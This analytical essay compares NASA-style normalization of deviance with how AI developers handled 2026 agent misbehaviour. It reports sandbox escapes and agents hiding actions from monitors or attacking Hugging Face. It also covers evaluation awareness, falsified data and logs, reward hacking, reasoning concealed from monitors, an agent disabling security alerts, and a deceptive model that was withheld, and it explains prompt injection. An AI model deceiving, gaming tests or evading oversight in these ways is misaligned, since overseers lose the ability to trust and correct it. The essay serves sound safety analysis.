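Layers of protection can make the estimated risk look even smaller. Suppose a sandbox fails once in 1,000 escape attempts, and a monitor misses one escape in 100. If the two failures are independent, an agent gets out unnoticed once in 100,000 attempts. If whatever lets the agent out also disables the monitor, it gets out unnoticed once in 1,000. A flaw that disables monitoring is a realistic possibility. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes a weakness that METR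 and Redwood Research found in OpenAI's internal systems, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

Alarm can also fade with repetition. "We have become numb to all this," Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in his newsletter after OpenAI's disclosure about the persistent model. He is an outside critic, so his remark is weak evidence of how OpenAI's staff felt. But the disclosure gives him some support, since it described a model breaking out of its sandbox in the tone of a software fault report.

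### Four pressures that need no ignorance

Both arguments assume that what people know about a machine strongly affects what they accept. Vaughan's history of the shuttle gives reason to doubt this, because the engineers could measure the damage and study its physics but still accepted it.

Barkett and colleagues extend this view to AI companies. They name four mechanisms that lead an organization to accept danger:

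- production pressure, which leaves the people urging caution to prove that something is unsafe
- false assurance from earlier successes
- structural secrecy
- the erosion of independent oversight, as when Boeing's employees did much of the safety analysis that the US regulator was supposed to check

None of the four mechanisms requires anyone to misunderstand the machine. Barkett and colleagues find all four at the leading AI developers, which compete intensely, treat an uneventful release as evidence of safety, lose safety researchers who say the companies put products first, and write and enforce most of their own rules. They also claim that AI combines mechanisms that appeared only one at a time in past disasters, but their own account of Challenger has schedule pressure and false assurance working together.

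They hold that the difference between an O-ring and a language model "heightens the concern, since what cannot be seen cannot be corrected." This is a good reason to expect harm, but it concerns correction rather than acceptance, since a company can be thoroughly alarmed by a fault and still be unable to fix it. They also observe that people often can't tell a worrying anomaly from an AI system's normal behavior, which bears more directly on acceptance. Staff who don't recognize a departure from the standard don't have to talk themselves out of being alarmed by it.

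Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they have proved little. One would also expect the resignations, the revised policies and the gap between test results and real behavior from organizations that are learning under difficult conditions.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger had made a related argument about the trust companies place in model outputs, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger worries mainly about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Companies let models act on such material, and usually nothing goes wrong. Over time they become less careful or drop human review because "it worked last time". He thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

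The statistics support Rehberger. An agent might read a million web pages safely because none of them contained an attack. That record shows that it rarely fails on ordinary pages but provides no evidence about hostile ones. His example also suggests that knowing a cause may not help much. Security researchers understand, at least in outline, that prompt injection works because a model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. If he is right, companies are growing careless about a weakness whose cause they know.

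Still, knowledge can matter a great deal when people are deciding what to do. Test results on cold rubber might not have made anyone at NASA more cautious before the Challenger launch, but they would have given Thiokol's engineers a stronger argument. A safety researcher who objects to releasing a model usually has a weaker argument, because they are uneasy about some transcripts but have no theory of what they mean.

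### What OpenAI cited when it went ahead

If companies need to know the cause of misbehavior before they can accept it, they should find that cause before they restart a model's training or release it. A company could instead point to a new safeguard, or to tests in which the misbehavior had become less common. OpenAI gave these grounds in 2026:

| Decision | A cause found? | A safeguard added? | A lower measured rate? |
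|---|---|---|---|
| Returning the persistent model to internal use, by July | In part: training in persistence | Yes: monitoring that can pause a session, and more control for users | No: monitors caught more of the misbehavior |
| Resuming reinforcement learning after two weeks, August | No | Yes: stronger isolation and monitoring | None reported |
| Restarting its largest training run, 28 August | No | Yes: new safety and security requirements | None reported for the run |
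| Releasing GPT-6 Astra, September | No, though OpenAI credited changes in training | Yes: monitoring and restricted access | Yes, on several tests |
| Resuming training of its most capable models, 1 October | Of the escape, yes; of the attempt, no | Yes: no internet access, and repairs to software | None reported |

The first decision is the closest OpenAI came to acting on a cause. It had an explanation, and it trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. But the test it described evaluated the monitors. OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved and found that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct and missed only minor cases. Mowshowitz objected that the model might be trying to get around its restrictions as often as before. He argued that OpenAI had improved its means of catching the behavior without fixing the underlying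 problem.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set a more demanding condition in August. The company would run smaller experiments to gather "more evidence of alignment" before it started its largest run. It started that run ten days later. OpenAI cited the new requirements when it announced the run, but did not report the results of the smaller experiments. Those results may have been good, but outsiders know only that OpenAI strengthened the environment around the model, which would be worth doing whatever made the agents misbehave.

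OpenAI's measures were too substantial for a company that had simply stopped noticing its agents' misconduct. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing it covers, and it kept many projects on hold until it had moved them to more secure systems. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face intrusion at between $4 million and $15 million.

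Astra is the only release in the table, and the only decision for which OpenAI offered all three kinds of grounds in some form. OpenAI credited the better behavior to work throughout Astra's training, from the choice of text at the start to more careful grading in reinforcement learning. That is plausible, since better grading should reward fewer shortcuts. To show that these changes caused the improvement, OpenAI would have to train a comparable model without them and find that it misbehaves more.

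The measured rates are more persuasive, but they also have limits. In one test, OpenAI started each task just after an automatic reviewer had refused an action. The model could stop, look for a safer method, try much the same thing again, or exploit a weak setting to bypass the reviewer. OpenAI counted the last two as failures, and Astra never tried to get around the reviewer. But after 100 independent tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 3 percent. OpenAI also modeled the ExploitGym trap on a known incident from July, so the trap is a better test of whether Astra would repeat that incident than of whether it would do something new.

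OpenAI soon had to pause again. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days. The configuration error explains how the model got out, but not why. Before restarting, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defenses. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then repaired. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

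Eleven days is enough time to patch software and close network connections, but probably not enough to train a second large model without the suspect tasks and compare the two. A company that pauses for weeks will therefore tend to resume with better containment, even if its researchers would like to know more about the cause.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company depends heavily on security during training because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". OpenAI has cut training off from the live internet and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

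OpenAI may have lowered its standard, or it may have found a responsible way to work with something it doesn't understand. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a guard for systems that are not understood, and the Therac-20's independent circuits protected patients from a software error that nobody had diagnosed. But the shuttle's second O-ring made damage to the first easier to accept. If OpenAI's working standard was once that its models should not try to escape and is now only that they should not succeed, it has come to accept the attempts. OpenAI denies that this is its aim. It writes in *Path to Astra* that monitoring cannot replace good alignment and that it wants future models never to trigger the monitors, though it has not made this a condition of release.

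### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, another post in Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes The Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools that might be unsafe.

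OpenAI had no published explanation for either fault, but a comparison with the previous model was enough for it to stop the release, much as Merck withdrew rofecoxib without an agreed mechanism. This is good evidence that people can't always explain away misbehavior when they lack a cause. No rival had forced OpenAI's decision, and Mowshowitz thought it left Anthropic, with its new Claude Opus 5.5, in a strong position.

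The decision is less reassuring about later models. OpenAI hopes to train the same base model further with reinforcement learning and make later GPT-6 models from it. That is sensible if the deception came from the last stage of training. If some of it came from an earlier stage, further training might remove it or might only make it harder to see, and the comparison that stopped the release can't distinguish between these possibilities.

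Altman told CNBC that withholding the model was part of the "normal course" of business, because the model would not have been good for users. It would be welcome if withholding deceptive models became normal, though a critic could say Altman was treating deception as an ordinary product defect.

### Safety findings or competitors' moves?

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to tell whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance. They expect a company that is learning to change its policies when it discovers something about safety, and to make its thresholds stricter or more precise. They expect a company that is normalizing deviance to change its policies in response to competitors, make their wording more permissive, and further entrench clauses that allow for competition.

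OpenAI already had such a clause in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a model needs at each level of dangerous ability. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that, under the April 2025 revision, OpenAI could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that the overall risk did not increase. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), however, a model at the highest level, called Critical, needs safeguards while it is still in development. OpenAI invoked that requirement for Astra in 2026, and did not cite the competition clause when it explained why Astra was ready for release.

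Anthropic loosened a commitment more plainly when its revised Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart of OpenAI's framework, took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that month that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy refers to competition directly, as the normalization reading predicts.

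Most of the later changes were instead toward more caution. OpenAI tightened its rules in August after the Hugging Face intrusion and the evidence about Astra, and again in the autumn after the September escape. It also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. In a 31 August post about improving alignment and security, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By this test, the companies seem to have been learning in the second half of 2026.

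There are two reasons not to lean on that result. One is that so much happens in this industry that almost any decision follows a competitor's move. Suppose rivals do something notable once every three weeks on average, at random times. The chance that at least one such event falls in the two weeks before a given decision is

$$1 - e^{-14/21} \approx 0.49$$

About half of all decisions would therefore appear to follow a competitor even if nobody paid attention to competitors. Researchers would need many more decisions than either company has made, or inside evidence of what the decision-makers discussed.

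The other reason is that organizations usually become stricter after a scare, even those drifting toward disaster. NASA imposed a launch constraint in 1985, then repeatedly waived it. The more informative evidence comes later, when a rule would delay a launch. At OpenAI, that evidence would be the record of exceptions to the ban on internet access, or of alerts that staff closed without pausing anything.

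Anthropic's latest decision doesn't fit Barkett and colleagues' test. The company delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, and told TechCrunch that it had decided this independently of any safety incidents. OpenAI says that its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it had no way of knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. It wants common standards so that careful companies don't fall behind. Competition can thus discourage caution even when no one misjudges a danger, and a better theory of misbehavior would not remove that pressure. Companies might also copy one another's caution, so a policy could become safer after a competitor's move. The two parts of the test would then give conflicting results, because the timing would suggest normalization and the stricter wording would suggest learning.

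### "The time for trial and error is over"

David Robinson made the organizational case after three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports on 12 major launches. He explained his resignation in The Atlantic in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) summarizes his objection to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable.

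The arithmetic supports his argument. If each launch had a 10 percent chance of a serious failure that nobody could find beforehand, 12 launches would have a 72 percent chance of producing at least one. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how bad the failures are, and he argues that an irreversible loss of control would do far more harm than a nuclear meltdown.

His examples include the two escapes that OpenAI had disclosed. In the September incident, the monitoring system was supposed to stop the model automatically but only alerted staff. He also mentions safeguards at Anthropic that a wrong setting had switched off. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes him calling such incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". A monitor that fails to stop a model and a safeguard left off by mistake are ordinary engineering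 faults, and preventing them does not require a theory of language models.

Robinson still thinks the missing theory matters. According to Mowshowitz's newsletter, he told the journalist Ezra Klein that alignment is a science problem, not an engineering one, because "we don't know how". He therefore wants companies to hire people from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. As far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with that experience. Before companies build much more capable systems, he also wants them to have new science to ensure that models choose safely when nobody is watching.

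The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports an OpenAI spokesperson's reply that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* adds that OpenAI pointed to more work with outside evaluators and to monitoring that catches problems earlier in training. The GPT-6.1 Astra case supports this reply, because OpenAI found the trouble before any customer did, but the Hugging Face intrusion supports Robinson.

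Some of his former colleagues went further than the spokesperson. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of the criticism "substantial and correct" and said that practices that worked for 2025's models could no longer prevent serious incidents. The employee known as roon defended iterative deployment as a great success. He argued that if the industry has now learned that going much further is too dangerous, it learned this by deploying models.

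Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI and regrets helping to popularize the term, answered that companies should learn from experience what they can't learn without it. He objects when they release something with flaws they already know about, because this gets the product out sooner but doesn't help anyone learn faster. By his standard, the persistent model is harder for OpenAI to defend than the July intrusion, because OpenAI knew that the model looked for ways around its restrictions and put it back to work among its own staff under closer monitoring. It could defend that choice if it were using the time to find out why the model behaved this way.

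## What is different when the anomalous system is a trained model?

Before OpenAI gave the persistent model back to its staff, it trained the model to remember its instructions better over long sessions. Replacing a worn jackscrew nut leaves the rest of the airplane unchanged, but training can adjust numbers throughout a model. Unlike an O-ring, a model can also recognize a test and offer reasons for what it did. People can therefore come to accept its faults in ways that were not possible at NASA or Alaska Airlines.

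### Repairs that can hide the fault

Training can change behavior that nobody intended to change. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the model became excessively flattering. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which suspected a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Engineering repairs can also have side effects, but an engineer can usually list the parts that a repair changes.

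Training may also remove the visible sign of a fault and leave its cause. Suppose an agent tampers with its tests in a fraction $m$ of runs, and its chain of thought mentions the tampering in a fraction $v$ of those. A monitor that reads the reasoning will flag a fraction

$$f = m\,v$$

If an agent tampers in 10 percent of runs ($m$) and mentions it in 80 percent of those ($v$), the monitor flags 8 percent of runs. Suppose the flag rate falls to 0.8 percent after retraining. The agent may now tamper in only 1 percent of runs, or it may still tamper in 10 percent but mention it in only 8 percent of those, since the flag rate would be the same in either case. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI finding that penalizing a model for reasoning about reward hacking can lead it to hide its bad behavior.

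Counting the altered files would settle that example, but counting acts is not always enough. In one OpenAI test, an agent records values above a permitted limit and can falsify the log to avoid a penalty. Between a late stage of reinforcement learning and the release of o3, misconduct in this test fell from 95.2 percent of runs to 0.7 percent. Reasoning about graders and oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming, fell from 54.9 percent to 2.7 percent. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not yet tell whether the model had learned to act well for the right reasons or had learned not to voice its metagaming. The model did falsify the log less often in the test, but o3 might still do so where it expects no grader.

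The usual cycle of repair makes this worse. Monitors catch some misbehavior, and developers turn those cases into tests and adjust the model until it passes. Whatever the monitors miss survives every round, while the model's record keeps improving. AECL's mistaken repair of the Therac-25 at least left the overdoses as visible as before. The burns at Yakima were evidence that the repair had failed, although AECL refused to accept them as such.

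### Tests that a model recognizes

Evaluation awareness can grow without anyone intending it. During part of o3's reinforcement learning, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests at that stage. The share of capability tests that the model mistook for alignment tests stayed at zero.

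The 2026 figures are mostly higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes results from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1 percent of samples, compared with 27.7 percent for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6 percent. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within months.

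This is not true of every model or every test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers six open-weight models. On prompts from an honesty test, at most 0.2 percent of any model's answers explicitly mentioned a test. But a model may notice a test without mentioning it. In its report on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's awareness of tests was significant and "not always verbalized".

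Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, avoided relying on what models volunteer. They showed 12 models a mixture of 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. If $s$ is the score a model gives a record for looking like a test, their main measure is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{test}} > s_{\text{real}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{test}} = s_{\text{real}})$$

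for one record of each kind picked at random. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three company families the newest model did best. Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided that it answers honestly, which nobody has found a way to check.

Models do behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. In *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Ivanov cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed a pattern inside Claude Opus 4.6 associated with being in a test, and misaligned behavior rose moderately. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to the start of a prompt telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 percent to 7 percent,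 while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 percent to 53 percent. Peralice's work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

In the best direct comparison so far, models behaved better in real use than in tests. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes the study, which Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published in November. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether an agent respects warnings and in roughly similar situations from real programming work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their success in the test depended heavily on what they guessed it was for. Models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 percent of the time when they guessed that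 it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the genuine warning for a trick. Developers therefore can't correct for evaluation awareness by marking every good result down a little.

### Volkswagen's software

Engineering has a precedent for a machine that detects when it is being tested. In 2015 US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software identified an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only then. On the road the cars emitted far more than the law allowed. Every laboratory reading was accurate but almost useless as a guide to ordinary driving. Researchers had exposed the gap by measuring the exhaust of cars on real roads, much as Hsu and Arnesen looked at real programming work.

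Volkswagen is only a partial precedent, because people there wrote the software on purpose. Investigators could look for the instructions, ask who had approved them, and have them removed. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that developers don't directly program each of a language model's behaviors, so a model may contain no such instructions, and there may be nobody who meant to deceive. Volkswagen's software also always made the cars look cleaner than they were, by design, whereas a model's guess about a test can make it look better or worse than it is.

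The most important difference in how anomalies come to be accepted is who knows about them. The engineers who wrote Volkswagen's software knew that the road results would be bad, whereas a developer whose model recognizes tests may sincerely believe the good test results. Normalization of deviance at NASA required people to see a burned seal and find a reason to fly anyway. If tests never reveal a model's bad behavior, its developers have no anomaly to explain away.

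### A reason for everything

When an agent does something odd, it usually gives a reason, either in its chain of thought or when asked. The crew at Macondo had to wait for an experienced man to suggest the bladder effect as an explanation. A language model can explain any anomaly as fluently as he did, within seconds, but as noted earlier, its explanation may be wrong.

Infobae mentions an OpenAI agent that switched off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack. The agent reportedly took the instruction to cover monitoring notifications as well. This explanation is only a hypothesis until someone runs the same task again without the Slack instruction, but a busy engineer might close the case without that test because it sounds like an honest misreading.

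A model's stated reasons have some value as evidence. Anthropic judged that the reasoning Claude Opus 4.8 voiced reflected its later actions well. But this evidence can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. Telling Astra that a monitor would read its reasoning could lead it to write less. In one of Apollo's tests, after falsifying some data, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims when a human asked about them.

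An agent's account of an anomaly can make it easier to accept while adding little to what people know about its cause. The account can also alert people to a problem. Without the agents' written reasoning, METR and Redwood Research could not have learned that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had called the attack unethical.

### The same fault in every copy

A company may run thousands of copies of one model at once. The copies have the same weights, so a situation that makes one misbehave is likely to make the others misbehave too. This affects their operating record long before anything goes wrong.

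Take 10,000 copies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the failures are independent, there will be about one a day, and the company will know about the problem within a week. Now suppose instead that the copies all fail together, on the rare day when some unfamiliar situation reaches every one of them. The average number of failures per day is still one, but the chance of a completely clean first year is

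$$(1 - 0.0001)^{365} \approx 0.96$$

The company would probably have no failures for a year, and then 10,000 in a day. Real copies fall between these extremes because users give them different work.

Aircraft of the same type also share a design, which is why Downer expects epistemic accidents to recur. But they fly different routes and age at different rates, so the most worn aircraft will usually crack first and give mechanics a reason to inspect the rest. Copies of a model don't wear, and a new version can reach all its users at almost the same time. The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack are an imperfect example of shared faults, because the attack involved two models and the agents were reading one another's messages.

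Checks can also be weaker when the evaluator was trained in much the same way as the model it tests, because the two may have the same blind spots. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic's evaluator models came largely from the same family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. OpenAI similarly used GPT-5.4 to search Astra's reasoning for signs that it was gaming its tests, and GPT-5.6 Sol to judge how realistic OpenAI's simulations were.

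Faults in a trained model are easier to repair because its copies are identical. A researcher who finds a fault in one copy has found it in all of them, and one update can reach every user. By contrast, after the crash of Alaska Airlines Flight 261, airlines had to inspect the jackscrew on each aircraft.

### Findings that expire

In early November 2026, peralice argued that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are in a test. Fable 5.2 came out four days later and cheated far less when told about the benchmark. The finding still held for the older models, but people were already moving on to the new one.

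Reassuring evidence can become outdated in the same way. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that a simulation realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Outside reviews can also be out of date before anyone reads them. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post in Mowshowitz's newsletter, discusses METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. The estimate concerned an internal model, not the Mythos 5.2 that Anthropic was releasing. The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR had tested was an early one, which was stronger at AI research than the released model.

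Rapid replacement also keeps changing the usual standard of comparison, the previous model. In a test of help with biological research, Anthropic's graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the results without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz thought this step alone was unlikely to be the dangerous one, but added, "The frog continues to boil." His earlier post *Claude Opus 4.8* quotes Anthropic's rating of its overall alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

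If a company accepts any new model up to 15 percent riskier than the last, after ten releases it could accept one about four times as risky as the model it started with, since $1.15^{10} \approx 4.05$. NASA changed its standard while the joint stayed the same, but with AI models both the standard and the system can change, which makes the drift harder to notice. A fixed reference point would help, such as requiring each new model to match a particular older one on the same tests, although evaluation awareness may eventually make those tests unreliable.

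The short service life of a trained model has some advantages. A company can retire a bad model in an afternoon, and a new model gives its staff a chance to re-examine the evidence. They are probably more likely to do so if they treat the release as a new system than as a continuation of the old one.

### What a saved model makes possible

Developers who save a model can rerun a case with one thing changed, which nobody could do with the Challenger launch. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra through simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the rules did not mention the internet. Changing the rules to explicitly forbid using it reduced this to 2 of 500 runs (0.4 percent).

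Repetition also allows researchers to study faults too rare for anyone to notice casually. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, it did so in none of 20,000. If the explanation had made no difference, each of the 17 cases would have had a one-third chance of falling in the smaller group, and the chance that all of them did would be

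$$\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^{17} \approx \frac{1}{129{,}000{,}000}$$

If Apollo Research had run the original task only 100 times, it would have had an 84 percent chance of seeing no falsification. The engineers who worried about cold O-rings had 23 shuttle flights to study.

Such comparisons need a convincing copy of the situation. To compare Astra with Sol in simulation, OpenAI took real tasks from its staff, kept each conversation unchanged, and had each model produce the next response while another AI system simulated the software tools' replies. A judge shown a real record and one of Astra's reruns took the rerun for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of the reruns, compared with 0.76 percent for the several models that had done the original work. The comparison held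 up fairly well when OpenAI set aside tasks on which either model had voiced such awareness, with Astra still receiving about 57 percent fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol.

Investigators can also search an agent's records, which they could not do with a burned-out rig, but only if the company has kept the records and hands them over. Ezell and colleagues say investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of and access to the system, and information about its tools. Public databases of AI incidents usually lack the most useful items, such as the chain of thought. The developer is therefore the main party with these advantages over investigators of a wrecked aircraft, and it also has the most to lose from what it finds.

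### From 2 percent to half a percent

Thousands of reruns produce rates, and a falling rate is the most persuasive good news a developer can offer. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 2 percent of a million runs a month. After retraining, the rate falls to 0.5 percent, and customers like the improved agent so much that they use it ten times as often. The number of incidents changes by a factor of

$$\frac{0.005 \times 10{,}000{,}000}{0.02 \times 1{,}000{,}000} = \frac{50{,}000}{20{,}000} = 2.5$$

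The agent is four times as reliable but causes two and a half times as many incidents because it is used more. If the rates in OpenAI's simulation held in ordinary use, Astra would cause as many incidents as Sol if it were used a little more than twice as much.

There is a good case for still using the rate to measure risk to users, who also get the benefit of each run. People judge airlines by accidents per flight, and they don't think flying has become more dangerous merely because more people fly. The case is much weaker for bystanders. Hugging Face gained nothing from OpenAI's tests, and the number of agents that attack it is what matters to a company in that position.

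People also come to accept a rate differently from a physical margin. A rate has no physical limit like Alaska's to check it against, so people look for a comparison, and they can usually find one that makes the rate look good. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports a ranking by the testing company Gray Swan in which the rate of reward hacking ran from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Almost any rate would look acceptable beside the highest figure in that ranking.

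An overall rate can also fall while something important gets worse. In OpenAI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, which the agents did at Hugging Face.

At NASA, somebody had to reclassify each burned seal as acceptable, but once a company describes misbehavior as a rate, its staff already expect some, and an individual incident no longer looks like an anomaly. An airline could ground the few aircraft with worn jackscrews, but the company can't prevent the faulty half percent of runs by withdrawing a few copies of the model, because every copy has the same tendency. It can instead limit the total number of incidents. If it would tolerate no more than 20,000 a month, then at ten million runs a month the rate would have to be at most 0.2 percent, and the agent at 0.5 percent would not be ready for that much work.
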